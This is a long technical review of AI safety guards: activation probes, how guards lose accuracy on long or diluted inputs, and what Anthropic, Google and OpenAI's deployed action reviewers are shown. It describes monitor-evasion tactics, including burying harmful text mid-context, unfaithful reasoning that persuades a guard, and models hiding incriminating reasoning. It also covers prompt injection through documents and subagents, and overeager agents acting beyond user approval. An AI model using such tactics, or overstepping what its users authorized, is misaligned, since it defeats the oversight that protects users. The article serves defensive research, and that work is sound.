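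An unfaithful justification can also persuade the guard. Suppose the museum agent writes in its reasoning that Ana probably works in accounting and needs the payroll file. A guard that has only the user's request and the email would see a file that nobody asked for, but a guard that also reads the excuse might accept it. Davies and Bearman point out that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to deceive it. For this reason, the designers of some deployed guards withhold the reasoning.

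If a developer uses the guard's findings in training to penalize a model for incriminating statements in its reasoning, the model may learn to omit those statements while continuing the behaviour. Merely knowing about a monitor can also change how a model reasons. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes an OpenAI finding that Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning disproportionately when it learned that a monitor was present.

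Reasoning also makes the guard's input longer. Wu and colleagues let their models write up to 6,000 tokens per prompt. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which reads 512 tokens at a time, would need 12 segments to cover that much text. Shorter reasoning would take less compute to check, but OpenAI found that models tend to be easier to monitor when they think for longer.

### Reading activations instead of text

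A probe avoids some of these problems by reading the guarded model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. By the time the model starts its reply, these numbers depend on everything it has received and written, including earlier turns, tool outputs and its own reasoning, so the probe doesn't need these as separate inputs. If the model has decoded a disguised request, the decoded meaning may be present in the activations even though it appears nowhere in the text, but the probe still has to learn how to find it.

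Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Training adjusts *W* and *b* and leaves the guarded model unchanged.

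Because the probe runs at every token, a single high score could block a harmless reply. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the totals over a sliding window of the latest *M* tokens before applying σ:

*z̄*ₜ = (1/*M*) × [(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*) + (*W*ᵀψₜ₋₁ + *b*) + … + (*W*ᵀψₜ₋ₘ₊₁ + *b*)]

The researchers set the window size *M* to 16 tokens. Suppose one token has a total of 10 and the 15 before it have totals of −2. Averaging gives *z̄*ₜ = (10 − 30)/16 = −1.25, which lowers the probability at that token from above 99.9% to 22%. If all 16 tokens had a total of 2, the probability would be 88%, so the probe can still respond to a moderate, sustained signal. In live use, the researchers replaced the window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number.

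Another difficulty is that each training label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences, and only one may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting the error at each token in proportion to exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. With τ = 1, as in their experiments, a token with *z̄*ₜ = 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with *z̄*ₜ = −3. The probe can then score the harmless beginning as harmless while adding almost nothing to the training loss, but a confident false alarm adds a lot.

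Probes add very little computation because the guarded model has already produced the activations they read. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, fewer than with the small classifier from their two-stage cascade and almost as few as with the large one, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the large classifier's than the small classifier's did, so the probe and the large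 classifier could each catch attacks that the other missed.

### The final Constitutional Classifiers++ system

The final system uses this combination to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as text, and the system combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

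Anthropic ran the system on production traffic for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%, slightly more than the 0.038% that the exchange classifier alone had refused.

The new system used over 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone, 3.5 units compared with 150. Newer models and software had already reduced the compute for a large exchange classifier to about 50 units. Using a probe to screen traffic for the classifier reduced it about 14 times further. Running the classifier on 5.5% of traffic would take about 2.75 units, which accounts for most of the 3.5.

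Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The rate of 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries is the lowest of any system in the paper, but one vulnerability is too few to show that the probe made the system more robust. If the system were exactly as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, red-teamers would find at most one vulnerability about half the time. There is much stronger evidence that the system costs less to run.

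### Two detectors from September 2026

Two papers from September 2026 also detect harm from activations, but from those of different models. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) probes the guarded model itself, Llama 3.1 8B. Its classifier, a small neural network with 12.6 million parameters, uses the final layer's activations at the last token of the prompt to classify the prompt as harmful or not.

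In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) judge whole agent traces with a detector called TACIT. It passes the text of the trace through a separate open model and probes that model, never reading the agent's own activations. TACIT therefore has the same information gap as any guard that reads the same text, but it may make better use of that text.

Jiao and Anderson tested guards on pairs of traces with identical messages and actions. In one trace of each pair, the description of the tool that the agent called was missing some information, which made the call unsafe. Three guards did no better than chance at giving the unsafe trace the higher score. But the researchers could rank up to 94% of the pairs correctly from the guards' activations, so the activations contained information about the difference that the guards' verdicts did not use. The signal almost disappeared when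 the researchers edited the description of a tool that the agent never called. It may still reflect an incomplete description more than danger in general, since every unsafe trace in this test had an incomplete description.

| | Khatri and colleagues | Jiao and Anderson |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | The guarded model's own | A separate model's |
| Material judged | Prompts | Full agent traces |
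| Main result | F1 of 99.1%, 82.7% and 83.5% on three datasets | Average F1 of 86.2% on six benchmarks, against 62.3% for the best existing guard |
| Main limitation | One model and no adversarial jailbreaks | 65.7% against 61.1% on benchmarks left out of training |

Both headline results should be read with some caution. Khatri and colleagues got their 99.1% on the WildJailbreak dataset, but they used only its plain requests and left out the jailbreaks. On the other two datasets, their probe did about as well as guards with 7 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues took the guards' scores from earlier papers, and on one dataset those scores measured how well the guards judged replies.

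TACIT's large lead comes mostly from training on the same benchmarks used to test it. When Jiao and Anderson trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth, the lead shrank from 24 points to less than 5. They also fully retrained the underlying model as a guard on the same data, and TACIT beat it by only 2 points. But TACIT was faster, taking 40 milliseconds per trace compared with 215 for Qwen3Guard, because it doesn't write out a verdict.

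Khatri and colleagues argue that probes give the defender an advantage, because an outside attacker can't observe the activations. An attacker can still try many prompts and see which ones get through, as Anthropic's red-teamers did.

To probe a guarded model, a developer needs its weights and software that exposes its activations as it runs. Customers of a closed model usually receive only text, so they depend on the provider to build a probe. A probe is also specific to one model, because the same position in the list of activations can mean something different in another model. When the provider changes the model, it has to retrain the probe.

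Customers can use TACIT's approach without the agent's weights, because they can run the agent's text through a model they control. Jiao and Anderson tested it on a benchmark of traces from five other agents, including some built on closed models such as GPT-4o. With that benchmark left out of training, TACIT had an F1 of 57.3%, compared with 49.3% for the best existing guard. But TACIT can't read the agent's reasoning if the provider withholds it.

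## Why guards shown more text can judge worse

Passing a guard the text it lacks may close the information gap, but it also lengthens the guard's input, and irrelevant text can change a guard's verdict. Two experiments measured this effect by adding only harmless text, which should have made no difference. In both, guards often missed harmful requests that they had caught without the surrounding text.

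### Short harmful samples in long texts

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guards, counting the strict and loose settings of two Qwen3Guard models separately. The test used about 15,200 harmful and safe prompts and replies from 17 benchmarks, each padded with passages from English Wikipedia. The padded texts had eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, with the original sample at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between.

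Recall on the harmful samples fell by 50 points on average from the shortest texts to the longest, while the share of safe samples that the guards passed fell by only 1.3 points. The table gives the recall of six guards.

| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
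| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

At the longest length, WildGuard caught 2 of 2,200 harmful samples. About 40% of its outputs were no longer valid verdicts and counted as errors, but it also labelled nearly all the other harmful samples safe. PolyGuard is the same size and kept half its recall, so size doesn't explain the difference. Reasoning before the verdict doesn't explain it either, because gpt-oss-safeguard reasons and lost only 15 points, while a reasoning guard from NVIDIA fell from 77% to 15%.

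A guard's length limit is therefore the amount of text it accepts, which can be far more than it judges well. Llama Guard 4 missed nine in ten harmful samples at 4,096 words, a small fraction of the context window PromptLayer lists for it.

Guards also caught harmful text more often at the start or end of a longer text than in the middle. For prompts, this difference grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. An attacker who controls a long prompt can therefore put the harmful text in the middle, where the guard is more likely to miss it.

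Harmful requests are rarely surrounded by Wikipedia text, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six guards with other filler. Recall fell by 41 points with real chatbot conversations, 35 with code and 33 with Chinese text.

### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler makes the text longer and the harmful sample a smaller share of it. Either change could cause a guard to misjudge the text. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of texts that grew just as long but contained only repeated copies of the harmful sample.

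| Text around the harmful sample | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Copies of the sample | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

Length alone lowered the guards' performance by about 18 points, roughly a third of the loss with filler. The rest seems to come from dilution, meaning that the harmful text makes up a smaller share of the input.

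The control may somewhat understate the effect of length. Repeating a request hundreds of times may itself make it look suspicious, and the copies put harmful text at every position, including the start and end, where guards detect it best. Both effects would raise recall on the repeated samples.

A second test avoids the repetition. On texts of about 8,000 words or more, the researchers blocked six guards' attention to everything except the harmful sample and the standard instructions. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equally short stretch of filler visible instead, recall fell to 24.0%. Shortening the input helped only when the harmful part remained. (The guards flagged 24% of these texts with no harmful content in view, so some of their correct verdicts on the full texts may have been luck.)

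### From attention to the verdict

A guard built from a language model bases its verdict on the last token of its input. In each layer of the model, that token takes in information from earlier tokens through attention, which gives every token a weight. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on some tokens leaves less for the others. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

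A simplified case shows how filler takes weight away from harmful text. A head first gives each token a score *s* and then makes its weight proportional to e*ˢ*. Suppose each of *n* harmful tokens scores *g* higher than each of *N* filler tokens. The combined weight of the harmful tokens is

*A* = *n*e*ᵍ* / (*n*e*ᵍ* + *N*)

With 50 harmful tokens and *g* = 4, the harmful text gets 93% of the weight among 200 filler tokens but only 8% among 32,000. Each harmful token scores equally far above the filler in both cases, so the drop comes from the added filler.

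Chen and colleagues measured these weights in six guards. As the texts grew 128 times longer, the average weight on the harmful sample fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, but it rose in the texts made of copies.

The next step is the score margin, the difference between the guard's scores for its two possible verdicts:

margin = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)

The guard answers "unsafe" if the margin is positive and "safe" if it is negative. If these are the only two options, a margin of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability of "unsafe", and a margin of −1 to 27%. On harmful samples, the margins of all six guards shrank as filler was added, and for several guards many dropped below zero, which changed those verdicts to "safe".

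Across the 48 combinations of guard and length, attention correlated with margin at 0.65 after controlling for length, and margin correlated with recall at 0.83. These correlations fit the explanation but can't rule out another cause.

An experiment on the attention heads provides more direct evidence. A few heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, consistently gave harmful text more weight per token than filler. Multiplying the weight on the harmful sample by eight in the top 5% of these heads raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had no benefit. Attention in these heads therefore affects the verdict, but boosting it helped much less than hiding the filler, which raised recall by 22 points.

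### Retrieved passages that change verdicts

LongGuard used filler to lengthen the text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested a more ordinary case, in which the guard receives the documents a RAG system retrieved for the user's query.

The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries and used a search program to find five Wikipedia passages for each. They tested three generations of Llama Guard and two general-purpose models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which they prompted to act as guards. Each guard *g* judged a query *x* alone and then judged *x*(RAG), the same query with its passages. A flip is a case in which the two verdicts differ, and the flip rate is the share of such cases:

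flip rate = (number of queries with *g*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*(RAG))) / (number of queries)

This measure is easy to calculate because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But it counts a corrected mistake the same as a new one, so She and colleagues separately checked which flips went from right to wrong.

On average, the guards flipped 10.9% of their verdicts on queries, and 72% of these flips were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It flipped 24% of its verdicts, and about 90% of those flips were from right to wrong, so its false negative rate must have risen by about 19 percentage points (0.24 × (0.90 − 0.10)).

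The researchers also tested the guards on 54,179 replies from eight models. They kept each reply the same and showed the guards its query with and without the passages. The guards flipped 8.4% of their verdicts. The replies had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 flips by hand, 30 for each guard, and found that 64% went from right to wrong. That share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, but 30 cases per guard give only a rough estimate.

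A guard that did well on queries did not always do well on replies. For example, gpt-oss-20b had the second-lowest flip rate on queries but the highest on replies, at about 15%.

### How well dilution explains the flips

One passage was enough to cause most of the flips. For gpt-oss-20b, the flip rate on replies rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight. The other guards' rates rose by at most 1.5 points as passages were added. She et al. conclude that input length is probably not the main cause.

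This may be consistent with dilution. Every passage dilutes the query further, but the first reduces the harmful share by far the most. A 15-word query on its own is 100% of the text. Adding one passage of at least 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, cuts its share to about 8%, and nine more cut it to just under 1%. That later drop is still large in relative terms, however, and in LongGuard drops of that kind kept lowering recall.

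The direction of the flips also changed, which the total flip rate doesn't show. When the number of passages increased from one to ten, the share of flips on queries that introduced a new mistake rose from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3 and from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4. A growing share of the flips were towards "safe", as expected from dilution.

The prompt's layout may also have limited how much the guards' judgments worsened. She et al. put the query last, after the passages, and labelled it as a question. LongGuard placed many of its samples, unlabelled, in the middle of unrelated text, where they were hardest for guards to detect.

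Dilution can't explain every flip, because it would push verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe". The researchers checked 200 flips on replies by hand, including 50 that involved harmless queries, and 46.5% of the 200 went from "safe" to "unsafe". Perhaps any change to the input can flip a borderline verdict.

The effect of the added text's topic is also unclear. In LongGuard, filler on the same subject as the harmful sample lowered recall by 2 to 4 points less than random filler did. In the RAG study, four of the five guards flipped fewer verdicts on replies when the passages were random. The measures differ, since recall reflects only missed harm and the flip rate counts changes in both directions.

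She and colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous. Adding the passages changed about 14% of the guards' verdicts, and this time two-thirds of the changes were corrections. The passages made guards more likely to answer "safe" whether the query was harmful or not. LongGuard shows a similar drift, as 11 of its 15 guards passed a larger share of safe samples among the longest texts than among the shortest.

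If the scores of harmful and harmless texts both shift towards "safe", a developer could recover some of the lost recall by lowering the threshold for long inputs. That would not work if the two groups' scores also became harder to tell apart. Neither study reports the AUC, which would distinguish the two cases. Sheta and colleagues measured AUC for their gradient detector, and it fell with longer inputs on Llama but not on Qwen.

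The added text could not have helped in either study, because the guard already had the harmful part and the filler contained nothing relevant. When the history does contain the missing fact, including it can help much more than the extra length hurts, as it did for the monitors that judged an agent's actions in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues.

### Checking the text in pieces

The simplest remedy for dilution is to split a long text into pieces, judge each piece separately and flag the whole text if any piece looks harmful. Developers already do this for guards with short length limits, as Meta's *Prompt Guard* recommends. Chen and colleagues used it to raise the harmful share of the text that the guard judges. Splitting the longest texts into pieces of 512 words raised the average F1 of six guards from 40% to 78%.

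The drawback of splitting a text into pieces is more false positives, because each piece, like each message in a conversation, is another chance to make a mistake. On the longest texts, the six guards wrongly flagged about 16% of the safe samples when they read each text whole. They flagged 35% when they read it as 64 pieces of 512 words, and 75% when they read it as 512 pieces of 64 words. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.4% per harmless piece would roughly account for the rise from 16% to 35%.

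The increase could be larger in practice. Before the test, the researchers removed every Wikipedia passage flagged by any guard in a group chosen from the same 15. Real documents still contain the passages that guards tend to get wrong.

To limit the damage, Chen and colleagues had the guard read the whole text first and kept its verdict if it was "unsafe". Otherwise, the guard checked the text again in pieces, using a table that set their size by the text's length and whether it was a prompt or a reply. For some texts, the table called for no second check. On a held-out part of the LongGuard benchmark, this method raised the average F1 from 64.9% to 82.0%, but it also raised the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, from 16.9% to 29.4%. The F1 is high partly because 58% of the benchmark is harmful. The longest texts also took almost three times as much processing.

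Guards that already handled long texts well gained little. On average across five benchmarks, one of NVIDIA's guards improved by 40 points and PolyGuard did not improve.

Splitting creates new information gaps, though it can also help. Suppose the book club's chatbot has written a 30,000-word reading guide, and a guard checks it for spoilers. If a ten-word sentence names the gardener as the murderer, it makes up 0.03% of the guide but 2% of a 512-word piece, so the guard is much more likely to detect it in the piece.

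Now suppose that no sentence names the murderer. Page 4 says the murderer wore the only green coat in the house, and page 70 describes the gardener hanging up his green coat. A reader of the whole guide knows who did it, but neither piece reveals this on its own, so the guard can judge both pieces correctly and still miss the spoiler.

Splitting can cause false alarms in the same way. The guide might have a chapter of members' wrong guesses, under a heading that labels them as wrong. If the heading ends up in one piece and "The gardener did it" in the next, the second piece looks like a spoiler.

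Overlapping pieces solve only part of this problem. F5's *Prompt Guard* describes a filter that splits text into pieces of 32 to 512 tokens and overlaps them so that the guard can use context that crosses a boundary. The overlap would keep the heading with the guess that follows it, but it would not bring together two mentions of a coat 66 pages apart. F5 also notes that smaller pieces can be faster to process but may miss important context.

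Splitting an agent's trace into pieces causes the same problem. The user's request and a proposed email may be thousands of words apart, and a guard that reads them in different pieces can't check whether the user asked for the email.

### Windows over a model's activations

A probe can use a small part of the text without losing the earlier context, because the guarded model has already processed the whole input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests attached to large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts, built the same way, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

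Dilution is easiest to see in a probe that averages its scores over all the tokens. If 100 of 900,000 tokens are harmful, their scores get only 1/9,000 of the total weight, so even high scores barely raise the average. The remedy is to average over a short sliding window, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and keep the highest result. For a window of *w* tokens ending at *t*, the score is

*v̄*ₜ = (αₜ₋*w*₊₁*v*ₜ₋*w*₊₁ + … + αₜ*v*ₜ) / (αₜ₋*w*₊₁ + … + αₜ)

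Here *v* is the score of one token and α is its attention weight. The researchers used windows of 10 tokens. The final score is the largest *v̄*ₜ in the text, so harmless tokens elsewhere can't lower it.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
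| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

The sliding windows nearly eliminated the problem, with only a small rise in false positives. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. But taking a maximum can also produce many false positives. One probe that kept the highest-scoring single token for each of its 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

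Each window's activations can reflect text from much earlier in the prompt. When the guarded model reaches the gardener's green coat on page 70, its activations may contain a trace of the coat on page 4. A guard that reads page 70 separately doesn't have that trace. A probe still has to learn to recognize the trace, and the test didn't measure whether probes can do this, because each harmful request was complete in one place.

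Dilution isn't inevitable. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro read each long prompt as text, in one piece, and missed no larger a share of the attacks than in short prompts. The smaller Flash Lite missed more than half of the attacks in long prompts. However, the harmful request was always at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Running models the size of Flash or Pro on every prompt is also expensive.

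### Sharpening selected attention heads

Another remedy adjusts the guard's attention and keeps the text whole. Chen and colleagues picked the attention heads that most consistently gave more weight to harmful text, then divided those heads' attention scores by a temperature τ below 1, which widens the differences between tokens. In the simplified case above, τ = 0.5 doubles *g* from 4 to 8, which raises the combined weight on 50 harmful tokens among 32,000 filler tokens from 8% to 82%.

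The real effect was smaller, because the researchers sharpened at most 10% of the heads. Across five benchmarks, the six guards gained 13 points on average, compared with 22 points for splitting. On the held-out part of LongGuard, the false positive rate rose from 16.9% to 21.9%, less than half the increase from splitting. The longest texts took 1.8 times as much processing as a single check.

Sharpening requires access to the guard's internals, so a customer who uses a guard through an online service can't apply it. It also depends on heads that already give some extra weight to the harmful text. If each fact looks innocent alone, like the two mentions of the coat, the heads may have little to amplify.

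### Compressing the trace

A trained summary can help with facts that matter only together. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE: Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression*, built a guard for long agent traces with two parts, a compressor and a reader. (It is unrelated to the test of guards on reasoning that is also called TRACE.)

The compressor is a language model that reads the whole trace followed by 16 extra tokens. The tokens start out meaningless, and training adjusts them, along with a small set of added parameters, so that the model's internal results at those 16 positions hold the information most useful for judging the trace. The reader then receives the original trace with the 16 results attached and estimates the probability that the trace is unsafe. The full trace stays in the reader's input because a summary this small inevitably loses details.

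In one example, one part of a text makes exaggerated claims for a product, another turns them into misleading advertising, and a third directs the advertising at consumers. No part is unsafe alone. The new guard detected the combination, but a competing guard called MAGE, which keeps updating a written memory, missed it. Like any guard with a running record, MAGE has to choose what to keep before reading the later parts, while the compressor chooses after reading everything.

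Hong and colleagues also tested the guards on texts that grew from almost nothing to more than 8,000 words. The new guard's score fell from about 79% to 76%, and MAGE's fell from 78% to 55%. The test used 200 texts and put the most relevant paragraphs first, so the important evidence was never buried in the middle, as it can be in real traces.

On one benchmark of agent traces, the guard was 91.6% accurate, compared with 80.2% for the same underlying model with ordinary training. On another, where traces average only two or three turns, the difference was 1 point, which suggests that the summary may help mainly with long inputs.

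Both parts of the guard read the full trace, so compression doesn't save compute. The published version judges finished traces, so to stop an agent in time, it would have to process the trace again before each action. People can't read the compressor's 16 outputs, so a reviewer can't check what it kept or left out.

### More reasoning and better prompts

Giving the guard more time to reason helped only slightly. When She et al. set gpt-oss-120b to high reasoning effort, its flip rate fell by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on replies. In about 20% of cases, the smaller gpt-oss-20b ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict.

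Reasoning may add little to a guard's accuracy even on short inputs. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared a guard trained with written reasoning to one trained without it, keeping everything else the same, and found that the reasoning did not improve accuracy. When the permitted false positive rate was very low, a lightweight guard that gave only a verdict kept far more recall than a reasoning guard built on a much larger model. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. The results can't show whether reasoning helps with long inputs, because the lightweight guard reads at most 512 tokens.

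She and colleagues also told the guards to ignore any retrieved documents and judge only the query or the reply. This instruction reduced flips on replies for all five guards and on queries for three of them. But for four of the five guards, new mistakes made up a larger share of the remaining flips on queries.

Telling the guard to ignore documents would also be dangerous in a system that faces indirect prompt injection. All the passages in the RAG study were harmless, so a perfect guard would have given the same verdict with or without them. If an attacker has planted an instruction in a document, the verdict should change, and a guard that ignores the documents will miss the attack.

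## What three deployed action reviewers are shown, and what is hidden from them

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run a guard that approves or blocks an agent's proposed actions. A guard that never reads a document can't detect an instruction planted in it, but the instruction can't mislead the guard either. Anthropic and Google rely on this trade-off and give their guards little or none of the text that the agent has read. OpenAI's guard receives much more.

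Anthropic's guard is part of auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code. OpenAI's guard, Auto-review, is part of its coding agent Codex. Google's guard, the User Alignment Critic, checks what the Gemini model does when it operates the Chrome browser. The two coding guards replace a person who would otherwise approve each risky step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention.

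### What each guard receives

The table follows the descriptions in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions it checks | Those that fixed rules don't settle, such as most shell commands | Those that need to leave the sandbox | Each action the agent proposes |
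| User's messages | Yes | Yes | The user's goal |
| Proposed action | The full command | The exact request | Metadata only |
| Earlier tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones | Not described |
| Tool outputs and documents | No | Relevant ones | No unfiltered web content |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes | Not described |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No | Not described |
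| Other information | Project instructions, some facts about the code repository, notes from the user's own software | Read-only checks, which it rarely makes | None described |

Claude Code allows most file reads and edits inside the project folder without a guard check. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder usually go to the guard, which works in two stages. A fast stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower stage reads the same input, writes out its reasoning and makes the decision.

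Auto-review runs less often because it checks only actions that have to go beyond Codex's sandbox, which limits the files Codex can change and whether it can reach the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720 and approved 713.

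The guard in Codex is itself a Codex agent, but it may not receive the whole trace. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, the guard receives the exact action and a compact reconstruction of the conversation. It lacks any relevant fact that the reconstruction leaves out, unless it looks that fact up.

### Why the designers withhold text

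Anthropic removes tool outputs because planted instructions enter the trace through them. It removes the agent's messages because the agent could use them to justify its actions to the guard. For example, the agent might write that the user had already approved a step, or that a file it is about to delete is certainly its own. Anthropic also strips the descriptions that the agent attaches to its tool calls, so that the guard judges what the agent does.

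In the museum example, the user asked the agent to send only an opening time, so the guard could block the email with the payroll file without seeing the web page that suggested the file. This is why Anthropic argues that the guard rarely needs tool outputs.

Parker makes a similar case for Chrome's critic. Because the critic is isolated from web content, a web page can't "poison" it directly. It has less context than the agent, but its job is simpler, since it only has to decide whether an action serves the user's goal.

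Planted text can still reach auto mode's guard indirectly, because an agent that has read it may copy some of it into a command, for instance as a comment in a script. The guard also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, so an outsider who can edit that file may be able to influence both the agent and its guard.

Anthropic therefore has another classifier scan each tool output before the agent reads it and add a warning if the text looks like an injection. An attacker has to get past this scan and then make the agent propose an action that looks like something the user wanted. But neither classifier can compare the planted text with the action, much as Anthropic's original chat classifiers couldn't compare the prompt with the reply.

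### Anthropic's test of other views

Anthropic tested whether showing the guard more information would help it catch overeager actions, in which an agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve of. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the guard perform worse. When the guard saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose to show the guard user messages and tool calls.

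It suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the verdict. The first part of this explanation fits the evidence that guards lose accuracy on long inputs. But Anthropic published no figures for the comparison, and it added two kinds of text at once, so either one could have caused the decline.

In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, by contrast, the full history helped a monitor catch injections. Part of that gain may come from the user's request, which auto mode's guard receives but the benchmark's narrower monitor did not. The attacks targeted the agent rather than the monitor, so the results are limited evidence of how well a monitor with the full history would resist text written to mislead it.

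### Auto mode's first results

Anthropic first measured the guard on three sets of actions. The first set contained harmless actions from its employees' ordinary work. The second contained overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The third contained attempts to leak data, which Anthropic generated.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Data leaks missed (1,000) |
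|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the fast stage had caught. The 17% comes from only 52 cases. If about nine got through, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, so an information gap doesn't seem to be the main cause. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes). The agent then tried to force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history, and the guard treated the vague request as permission. The guard already had the user's words, so tool outputs would probably not have settled whether the user had agreed. Anthropic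 tried to fix the problem by changing the guard's prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

For some actions, Anthropic has since stopped letting the user's consent affect the guard's decision. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a category of actions that the guard should never approve, including sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

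Users can also forbid an action in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish its changes. The guard then blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction. But the guard finds the restriction by rereading the conversation before each decision, so it loses the restriction if Claude Code removes the message containing it when shortening a long conversation to save space. A written deny rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the conversation.

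False alarms do less damage in this system than in one that ends the session, because the agent looks for a safer way to continue after a block. Claude Code asks the user to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

### Work passed to subagents

An agent can give part of its task to a subagent, another agent that works separately and reports back. This makes it harder for a guard to judge what the user authorized. In the subagent's conversation, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages. If the main agent has misunderstood the user or obeyed a planted instruction, its orders to the subagent look like the user's own.

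Suppose the museum agent tells a subagent to collect the payroll file and email it to an outside address. A guard that receives only the subagent's conversation would see what looks like a user's request to do this. The guard on the main conversation has the user's actual request, so it can detect that the agent invented the task.

Auto mode's guard therefore checks the task description before the subagent starts, then checks each of the subagent's actions under the usual rules. When the subagent finishes, the guard reviews the subagent's full history of actions, because something the subagent read may have hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the results but still passes them to the main agent.

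According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code added the check before the start in version 2.1.178. From version 2.1.222, the guard also reviews messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

These checks require extra calls to the guard, but they recover a fact that delegation would otherwise hide. They also show that two views can share the category "user messages" even when only one of them contains messages the user wrote.

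### Where a value came from

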